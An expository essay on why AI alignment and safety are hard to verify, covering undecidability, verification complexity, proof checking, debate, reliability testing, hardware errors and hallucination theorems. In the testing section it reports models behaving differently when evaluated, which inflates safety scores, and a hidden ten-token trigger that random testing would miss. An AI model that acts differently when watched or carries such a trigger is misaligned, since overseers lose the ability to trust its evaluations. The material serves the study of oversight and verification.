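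Current hardware can check every prompt only up to a much shorter length. If a token takes a trillion operations, a chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second can process about 50,000 tokens a second. A million such chips could run all three-token prompts, with a one-token answer to each, in about a day, but would need three centuries to run all four-token prompts.

Physics rules out checking a language model on every input. But people rely on plenty of software that nobody could test exhaustively. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that people trust a sorting algorithm because they can prove it puts every list in order, regardless of how many lists it has sorted before. The limit on exhaustive testing matters only if there is no similar way to verify AI systems without testing every input.

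### Rice's theorem and the choice of program

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no program can always decide correctly whether a given program has it. The theorem applies to checking capability as much as to checking alignment, since "always gives the correct answer" is also a property of behaviour.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. Suppose a program searches for the solution to a puzzle and opens a safe if it finds one, which it is not supposed to do. The program is safe exactly when its search never succeeds. A gatekeeper that could recognize every safe program could therefore tell which computations never finish, which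 Turing showed is impossible. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes is safe, because Goldbach's conjecture, which says there is no such number, is still open.

Watching a program run will eventually expose any forbidden action it takes, but can never prove that it won't take one later. For a rule such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", watching can't show that the program breaks the rule or that it follows it. A customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer, and a program that has answered every customer so far may never answer the next one.

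In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answers that the argument does not rule out practical safety work. Rice's theorem supports this reply because it concerns methods that work for every program, whereas a developer needs to check only one program and can choose which one to build.

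### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers assemble AI systems from parts with proven properties, using operations that preserve those properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A network with a fixed number of layers always stops. A language model writes until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut it off after a set number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit on the number of calls.

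If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run all 2ᴸ inputs and judge each output. Melo and colleagues call alignment in this case "decidable, though intractable". They mainly emphasize halting, but the fixed input length is also necessary. For example, a program that takes a number n and reports whether the nth even number above two is a sum of two primes always stops. But showing that it never reports a failure for any n, however large, would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

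One suggestion for making the check practical is to keep the number of possible states near 2⁸⁰, far below 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. At one operation per state, a single current chip could work through 2⁸⁰ states in about nine months. But a system with 2⁸⁰ states can hold only 80 bits, less than the information in a five-token prompt, so no language model could have so few states.

They also propose a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward, such as

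U = R(s) − α exp(βt),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and t is the running time. A step counter outside the system will stop it whatever its goals are. The penalty will stop it only if the system really tries to maximize U, which is the sort of thing the check was meant to establish. And a harmful program can also stop on time. Melo and colleagues accept this, and claim only that halting makes alignment checkable in principle.

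To avoid the exhaustive check, they make a more practical suggestion, which is to have a judge program examine each output as the system produces it and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. Even at the 1,000 decisions per second of Yao's imagined system, the judge would examine far fewer cases than the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and writing the judge means specifying what people want, which was the original problem. Filters that read prompts instead of outputs have a further weakness. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reports a proof by Ball and colleagues that for some language models, no efficient input filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

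### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and a limit on size

One reply to Melo and colleagues is that undecidability returns when the certificate has to cover every finite machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and a list of which can send messages to which. A checker can always examine one given network, but a general method for certifying safety properties across every possible finite network would have to do what Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

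His proof uses a sentence that describes the complete run of a program, so that some finite structure fits the description only if the program halts. Deciding whether any finite structure fits would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof requires structures of unlimited size, since a program may run for any number of steps before it halts.

If physical limits prevent any machine from holding more than N bits, there are only finitely many configurations, and a search through them must end. But that search can be enormous. For example, if each of 20 computers may or may not be able to send messages to each of the 20 (itself included), there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible networks, more than the whole universe could have checked one by one so far.

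Sometimes a short argument covers systems of every size. For example, if each computer in a line passes messages on to the next, a message from the first will reach the last, however long the line is. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that settles every such question, but people can still prove particular answers.

Another argument in the same reply is that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard if the specification language is expressive enough. This is a worst-case result, and developers have some freedom to choose specifications and systems that are easier to check.

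### The cost that a time limit leaves

Pérez-Acle works out how much computation the gatekeeper still needs. Suppose no program may run for more than T steps. The gatekeeper can always be right by running each program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no harm. No method that is always right can be much faster on every program. If one were, somebody could write a program that runs that method on its own code, gets the verdict before its T steps run out and does the opposite, making the verdict wrong.

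Checking a program with m bits of memory can take up to 2ᵐ steps. Melo and colleagues infer that verifying any computer takes a much larger computer, which seems too pessimistic about memory. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. For a program with no outside input, about twice as much is enough, because the checker has to store only the program's current state and a step counter. However, unless m is small, 2ᵐ steps would take too long for anyone to run.

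In one of Pérez-Acle's simulations, eight gatekeepers were each tested on programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran every program to the limit was always right, while the other seven, including one that ran programs for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were always wrong. Such programs have to be designed, though. Among 2.2 million random programs, running each one for 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe.

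A verifier that may reject safe programs can handle programs that try to contradict its verdict. The Linux kernel has such a verifier for eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the kernel. It admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it would reject such a program, along with some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules n bits long that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve a safe program about n bits long. This approach therefore reduces capability rather than safety, because it still keeps unsafe programs out.

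*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) attributes a related limit to the gap between what a formal system can describe and the information in individual cases. The paper makes clear that this argument doesn't depend on computing power. Faster hardware wouldn't change the limit, although adding axioms could.

A system that rewrites its own code needs a new check after each change. No algorithm can predict, for all such systems, whether a safety property will survive the next change. But developers can make the system wait for the check to finish, or accept only changes that come with a proof.

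### Hardness results for neural networks

A trained network has a fixed size, so the results that matter most for it are about how much computation it takes to check its behaviour. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem, in its strict form, does not apply to deployed language models because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying simple properties of neural networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. For any fixed combination of units outputting zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 units and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver still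 proved several properties, because it could rule out vast numbers of combinations at once.

Later work found cases where verification is harder. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for one simplified kind of transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Verification is then as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Yao identifies settings where checking safety is coNP-complete. Großmann argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but adds that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

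Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether an AI system can check that its reading of its own rules is consistent. Each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints exclude some combinations. In Young's example, the rules are to be helpful, to be honest and to protect privacy:

- "Helpful" means either providing what users request or serving their best interests.
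- "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations.

A system that provides what users request must record conversations, since good answers draw on what was said earlier. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests. With n terms there are 2ⁿ possible readings, and Young proves that finding a consistent reading is NP-complete.

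Young infers that a system which answers quickly can't have checked its interpretation completely. That follows only when the rules form a hard instance, and even then developers could run the check once, before deployment. The example has just eight readings, but it reveals a different problem. Five of the readings satisfy the constraints, and a consistency check can't show which of the five the people who wrote the rules meant.

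### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal adds that testing is also a barrier, because a practical checker can try only a limited number of inputs. Two systems may agree on all of those inputs but differ on others, so that only one is aligned. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any input above θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a checker that tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

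But a checker with access to the code can read θ. A checker that sees only outputs could try the input 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The barrier is serious for people who test a large network from outside without knowing where to look, but it doesn't apply to proofs, which work from the code.

Agarwal combines the two barriers into a trilemma. No checker can be sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast for all systems, although any two are possible together. Completeness seems easiest to give up, because a developer needs only one useful system to pass. Rejecting other aligned systems wastes capability and money but doesn't let a misaligned system through. A system that is refused a certificate may still be perfectly aligned, since the trilemma limits only what people can establish about a system's behaviour.

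Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that tracks the range of values each unit can take, certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more.

This experiment shows a weakness of one method more than a general barrier. With two inputs, each unit switches between zero and positive output along a straight line, and 32 lines can divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would take at most 529 easy calculations.

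### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Language models are far too large for exact checks of this kind. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of an annual competition that compares verification tools, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Over the years, the competition's benchmarks have ranged from the collision-avoidance networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. A trillion-parameter language model is about 7,000 times larger than VGG-16.

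The properties being proved are modest. For an image classifier, a typical task is to prove that tiny changes to one picture can't change its label. The proof doesn't cover any other picture or show that the classifier does what people want it to do.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

A checker has much less to do if someone else supplies the evidence. In Young's problem, finding a consistent reading of the rules may take 2ⁿ attempts, but a checker who is given a proposed reading only has to go through the list of constraints once.

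In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks it with a small, fast proof checker. The supplier does the hard work of constructing the proof, and the recipient doesn't run a program that comes without one.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, after several independent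 checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could accept the proof without understanding it or trusting Claude, as long as they trusted Lean's checker and confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state.

Not every true claim has a short proof. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most computer scientists believe, then some systems are safe on every input but have no certificate that a checker could get through in polynomial time. Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks questions, can handle some of these cases. Suppose a formula with 309 yes-or-no variables is true exactly when a system misbehaves, and a powerful but untrusted prover claims that none of the 2³⁰⁹ combinations makes it true. The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and colleagues introduced in 1990, tests the claim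 in 309 rounds:

1. The checker rewrites the formula as a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The claim is now that the polynomial adds up to zero over all combinations.
2. The prover adds up the polynomial over every variable except the first and sends the result, a polynomial in one variable. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
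3. The checker puts a random number in place of the first variable, which gives a new total for the prover to justify in the same way. They repeat this for each variable.
4. When every variable has a number, the checker evaluates the original polynomial and compares the answers.

A prover that lies about the total must eventually send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes the lie. If the formula has 1,000 clauses and the arithmetic is modulo a prime just above 2³⁰⁹, a lie succeeds with probability below 10⁻⁸⁷.

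Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, so a weak checker can verify answers to even the hardest problems in PSPACE with help from a strong enough prover. But unless the prover finds some structure in the formula, it has to add up 2³⁰⁹ terms, which is physically impossible for the prover too.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea using a human judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. If one system misreports the result of a trillion-step calculation, the other can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until after 40 rounds the judge has a single step to check. With ideal debaters, debate also covers every problem in PSPACE. In practice, it can fail if the judge gets the last step wrong or the honest debater can't find the flaw in a complicated argument.

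A sound certificate may also apply only rarely. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) tests a certificate for how sensitive a text's embedding (its representation as a list of numbers) is to edits. The condition the certificate depends on held for 98–100% of long paragraphs, but for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, the kind an attacker might send.

### What a proof about the world requires

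The Riemann hypothesis has an exact mathematical statement even though nobody has proved it, but we have no comparable statement of what it means to run a hospital well. The proof checker Lean will accept a valid proof of a formal statement even if that statement doesn't express what was intended.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three requirements: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

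Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, so a guarantee about the world can't be stronger than the model behind it. He thinks that models detailed enough for a proof, and the measurements they require, are out of reach for the threats that worry people most, such as AI-designed pathogens.

The objection is strongest for systems that act on people and societies. It is much weaker for a robot arm that must stay inside a cage, or an agent that must not write outside one folder, because the relevant part of the world is simple and engineers built much of it. Pérez-Acle suggests writing requirements so that a program's visible actions can establish compliance. For example, a program might be required to call an audit program before it changes any file. Rules like this can keep an AI system within limits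 that people have chosen, but they don't establish that its goals match people's goals.

Finite computing power is only part of the difficulty with the larger cases. A machine with unlimited memory would still need data on how a drug affects patients, and someone would still have to decide which side effects are acceptable. Better knowledge of drugs would help the system treat patients and help people verify it, so the lack of a good world model limits both capability and verification.

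### Testing for very low failure rates

When nobody can prove that a system will behave correctly, developers test it. If the system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion tests with no failures.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic version of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing it for three billion hours would take about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs as a way to avoid this testing. Multiplying the programs'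 failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and demonstrating that would take as much testing.

AI systems that answer text requests are easier to test, because each trial is short. At the 1.8 joules per token given earlier, three billion answers of 1,000 tokens would use about 1.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the annual electricity use of 140 American homes. Judging the answers is harder, and at a minute each would occupy 25,000 people full-time for a year. A second AI system could judge them faster, but the count would leave out any failures it missed.

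A system that passes the test could still fail. At 1,000 decisions per second, a failure rate of one in a billion produces about 32 failures a year.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those the system will meet in use, but an attacker deliberately chooses unusual requests. If a system misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase of ten tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible phrases, and three billion random requests will almost certainly miss it. Models may also behave differently when tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that awareness of testing can inflate safety scores.

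These difficulties affect claims about alignment more than most claims about capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes showing that a system can do something from showing that nobody can make it do something. One correct proof shows that a system can prove a hard theorem, even if it failed a thousand times before, but a thousand harmless answers don't show that the next one will be harmless. The paper therefore considers a 99.9% benchmark score less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Showing that a system will never make an arithmetic mistake would take just as many tests, but people who can tolerate an occasional wrong answer can use a good calculator without that guarantee.

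## Hardware errors and limited computation per answer

A calculator with a flawless program can still give a wrong answer if heat flips one of its bits. An AI system with the right objective can fail in the same way. It can also fail because an answer takes more computation than the system has, or because the system never learned the fact it needs.

### The energy cost of avoiding errors

A memory cell or switch holds a bit by keeping it on one side of an energy barrier. Heat jostles the bit constantly, and now and then a jolt carries it over. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* gives the chance of this as

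p = exp(−E/kT), which means that E = kT ln(1/p),

where E is the height of the barrier. An error probability of one in 10⁹ requires a barrier of about 21 kT, and one in 10¹⁸ requires about 41 kT. Doubling the barrier therefore makes errors a billion times rarer. At room temperature, 41 kT is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 60 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

The formula covers only a very short time. Kish and Ferry (2017), in *Information entropy and thermal entropy*, point out that a bit gets a new chance to flip each time the thermal jostling renews itself. If that takes a time τ, then keeping the error probability at p over a longer time t requires

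E = kT ln(t/(pτ)).

This formula doesn't depend on Landauer's principle, which most physicists accept but Kish and Ferry reject. If a machine stores 10¹² bits for a year and τ is a trillionth of a second, the bits have about 3 × 10³¹ chances to flip. A barrier of 73 kT would keep the expected number of errors to one, and a barrier of 93 kT would reduce the chance of any error to one in a billion.

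A carefully controlled switch can recover some of the barrier energy, so it can turn less energy into heat than the height of the barrier. *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching* (2012) estimates that a practical switch with error probability p loses about 2kT ln(1/p). *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) derives a similar limit from the entropy produced by each switching event, and *Charge discreteness and the energy efficiency of information erasure* (2026) finds the same trade-off in memory cells. Perfect reliability would take unlimited energy, but each thousandfold reduction in the error probability takes only a small, fixed amount more.

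Current chips use far more energy per switching operation than they need to keep thermal errors rare. Ho and colleagues give a range of 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for switching one gate, which is at least 24,000 kT. *Thermal noise driven computing* puts the energy needed for low-error operation at about 70 kT per bit. Thermal noise would become a serious design problem only if engineers made switches hundreds of times more efficient.

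### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A machine can be more reliable than its parts. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed how to build one, in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. The simplest version runs three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy errs with probability η and the majority gate itself errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

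η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The bracket with η² and η³ is the chance that two or three copies are wrong. If each copy errs 5% of the time and the majority gate errs 0.1% of the time, one vote reduces the error to 0.8%. Repeating the process with three copies of this larger circuit reduces it to 0.12%. The error cannot fall below 0.1%, because the last gate itself errs that often.

If ε is one-sixth or more, repeated votes push the error towards 50%, where the output is no better than a coin toss, however good the copies are. Voting also works poorly just below this threshold. With gates that err 8% of the time, the error settles at about 10%.

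The one-sixth limit applies to three-way votes. Sun (2025) calculates in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that five-way votes can tolerate gate errors of up to 23%. Every design has some limit, because a gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information about any one input. A gate with k inputs can combine k weakened signals, but if k(1 − 2ε)² is 1 or less, the signal still fades as the circuit gets deeper. For two-input gates, the most common kind, Unger (2007) proved an exact threshold of about 8.86% in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*. The proof covers formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place, and Unger conjectured that the same threshold holds for all circuits.

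Redundancy can require a huge number of parts. Von Neumann's first general construction triples the number for every layer of the circuit, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. His second construction, called multiplexing, needs far fewer. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and counts a signal as "yes" if at least 93% of them are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, a restoring stage compares wires at random and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off, so small errors don't build up.

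This works if each gate fails less than about 1.07% of the time. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, the probability that an operation malfunctions is about 3% for a bundle of 1,000 wires, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 10,000 and 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ for 20,000. Doubling the number of wires roughly squares the failure probability, as doubling the energy barrier does. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical.

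Modern parts fail so rarely that they need much less redundancy. Sun shows that circuits built from unreliable gates must be deeper by at least a constant factor, which is only about 1.06 for two-input gates that fail 1% of the time. The same approach works for neural networks. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) finds that networks of faulty neurons can compute reliably if the neurons' error rate is below a sharp threshold, and estimates that biological neurons are below it.

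All these results assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann called his own assumption of a constant failure rate unrealistic, and warned that a machine can keep repeating its mistakes unless its wires are randomly mixed. Voting also can't correct a mistake that every copy shares, such as an error in the program.

### Getting rid of errors at the physical limit

Erasing the record of each corrected error releases heat, but the amount is tiny for ordinary machines. Correcting a billion one-bit errors a second at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻¹² watts.

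Heat would be a serious problem for the one-kilogram laptop that Lloyd imagined, because errors would arise throughout its volume but the heat from correcting them could leave only through its surface. Lloyd calculates that even at the laptop's extreme temperature, the surface could radiate only about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so at full speed the laptop could tolerate no more than about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that error rate, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits, and would use up energy equal to its mass in less than a nanosecond.

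Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run below its maximum speed. A slower machine makes fewer errors per second and has more time to remove them. It can therefore still compute correctly, but it can't compute as much.

### Silent data corruption

The hardware errors that trouble AI developers mostly come from defective chips. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports a fault. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

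In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. In 2023 Shaobu Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in 10,000 caused silent corruption. Google wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two.

Meta gave more detail in 2024 about training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days, silent data corruption caused 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions. That is one detected case per 400 years of a single chip's running time, or roughly one per 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The true rate was probably higher, since undetected corruption doesn't interrupt training.

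More recently, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the training loss (the usual measure of a model's prediction errors) stays about the same on faulty machines while the parameters drift away from the values that correct calculations would give. This drift doesn't show that the model has different goals, because two training runs on perfect hardware also end with different parameters if they start from different random numbers.

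Other corruptions are more obvious. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed sudden spikes in the loss and invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. They developed a method that detects suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step, and it worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that some parts of a model are much more vulnerable than others. In the forward calculation, the lasting damage came from faults in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier tokens matter. Protecting the vulnerable calculations kept training close to normal and slowed it by only 1.65% to 6.76%, far less than the overhead of running everything three times.

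Trained networks tolerate random errors well but are vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. In 2019 Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits among the 93 million that stored an image classifier's parameters, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When they chose the bits carefully, 13 flips reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Low rates of accidental error therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can change bits in memory.

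### Sikka and Sikka's limit on computation

Even perfect hardware performs only a limited number of operations. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that this limit makes language models unable to carry out or check many tasks. They estimate that a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes about N²d operations regardless of the task. On their computer, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was a request to explain renewable energy or a number puzzle.

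They then use the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It says that some problems can be solved within a given time limit but not within a sufficiently smaller one. Sikka and Sikka infer that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer reached by luck as a hallucination. A second model with the same limit on computation couldn't check the first one's work.

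The basic idea is sound, since nothing can finish a trillion-step calculation in a billion steps. But the theorem about n³ doesn't follow, because the time hierarchy theorem shows only that hard problems exist. It doesn't show that any particular task is too hard at the input sizes people use.

Sikka and Sikka's own examples illustrate the difficulty. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens, and N²d is at least 4n⁴d operations, well over n³. In another example, they say a model can't work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, because listing them takes about nᵏ steps. But the model can count the strings without listing them, by calculating nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications.

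Transformers are also limited in how many steps they can perform in sequence, which is a stricter limit than the total number of operations. A transformer does most of its work for each token in parallel, in a fixed number of layers, so it has trouble with calculations in which each step depends on the last. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems suited to this kind of parallel work, but that it can solve every problem in P if it first writes out a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. These results describe what some transformer could do in principle, which training may not achieve.

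### Long reasoning, tools and checkers

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this lets them escape the limit, partly because each step still performs the same limited amount of computation. But an ordinary processor also does a small, fixed amount of work in each clock cycle, and it can run very long programs by using many cycles. A model that writes 100,000 tokens performs at least 100,000 times as much computation as it does for a single token.

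Their other reason is that models can't write enough tokens, which is a real constraint. They cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, once the stack got tall enough. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, or about ten million tokens at ten tokens a move.

A model with access to a computer can write a program of a few lines that prints every move, instead of writing out the moves itself. A program can also solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Sikka and Sikka calculate that confirming the best route through 20 cities means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others, if the checker uses no shortcuts. A standard method from 1962 needs only about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Sikka and Sikka accept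 that systems which combine models with other methods can do more than a model alone.

Their claim about checking is weaker still. As with proofs, a check can take far less work than the original task, and matrix multiplication is again a good example. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B without multiplying them:

1. Choose a random list r of zeros and ones.
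2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

Freivalds' algorithm checks whether C is the product of matrices A and B by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so thirty rounds, each with a new random vector, leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing an error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, thirty rounds take about 90 million multiplications, while recomputing the product by the standard method takes a billion. The check catches mistakes by a faulty chip as well as by a model.

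Checkers also prevent small errors from building up over a long task. If a model wrote each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge's proof correctly with probability 99.9999% and nothing checked its work, the chance of getting every line right would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects a faulty step, so a model can correct it before building on it. Von Neumann's restoring stage similarly keeps errors from building up in a bundle of wires.

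The limit on computation per answer therefore mainly affects models that work alone and have to answer quickly. It restricts what they can work out, whatever they are trying to achieve. Tasks with no efficient method remain out of reach for people and for models with tools. Not every task has a checker like Lean, so an early misunderstanding in a long business negotiation, for example, may affect everything that follows.

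### Theorems about false statements

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as facts. In a well-known 2024 proof, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli number all the language models of a given kind and all possible prompts. They then define the "correct" answer to prompt i as one that differs from the answers of the first i models, so every model is wrong about infinitely many prompts.

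The argument resembles Turing's proof about halting, and faster computers don't affect it. But it shows only that there is a set of correct answers that no model fully matches, and the proof constructs that set specifically to differ from the models' answers. It doesn't imply that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. The argument also requires infinitely many prompts. If prompts have a maximum length, a large enough table could answer all of them correctly, although for realistic lengths the table wouldn't fit in the universe.

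*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that errors on infinitely many prompts can still be extremely rare. For example, a model might fail only on prompts longer than a million words, which hardly anyone sends. The paper argues that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. Like random testing, this result covers the prompts people usually send, not those an attacker chooses.

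Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nobody can work out a birthday by reasoning. They show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share never seen at all. Neither error-free training data nor more computing power would solve this, because the model would still lack data on the birthdays it hasn't seen.

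The model could still answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. They attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80% confidence would lose a point on average by answering and does better to abstain.

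Abstaining makes a model less useful but not less honest. Xu and colleagues' proof would count "I don't know" as an error whenever the correct answer is something else, so their theorem doesn't show that a model has to say anything false. A system can make only true statements, as Nayebi's third objective requires, if it is allowed to leave some questions unanswered.

In other theorems, "hallucination" has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a statement is a fact only if it can occur in the kind of documents the model learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, so the first correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as a hallucination.

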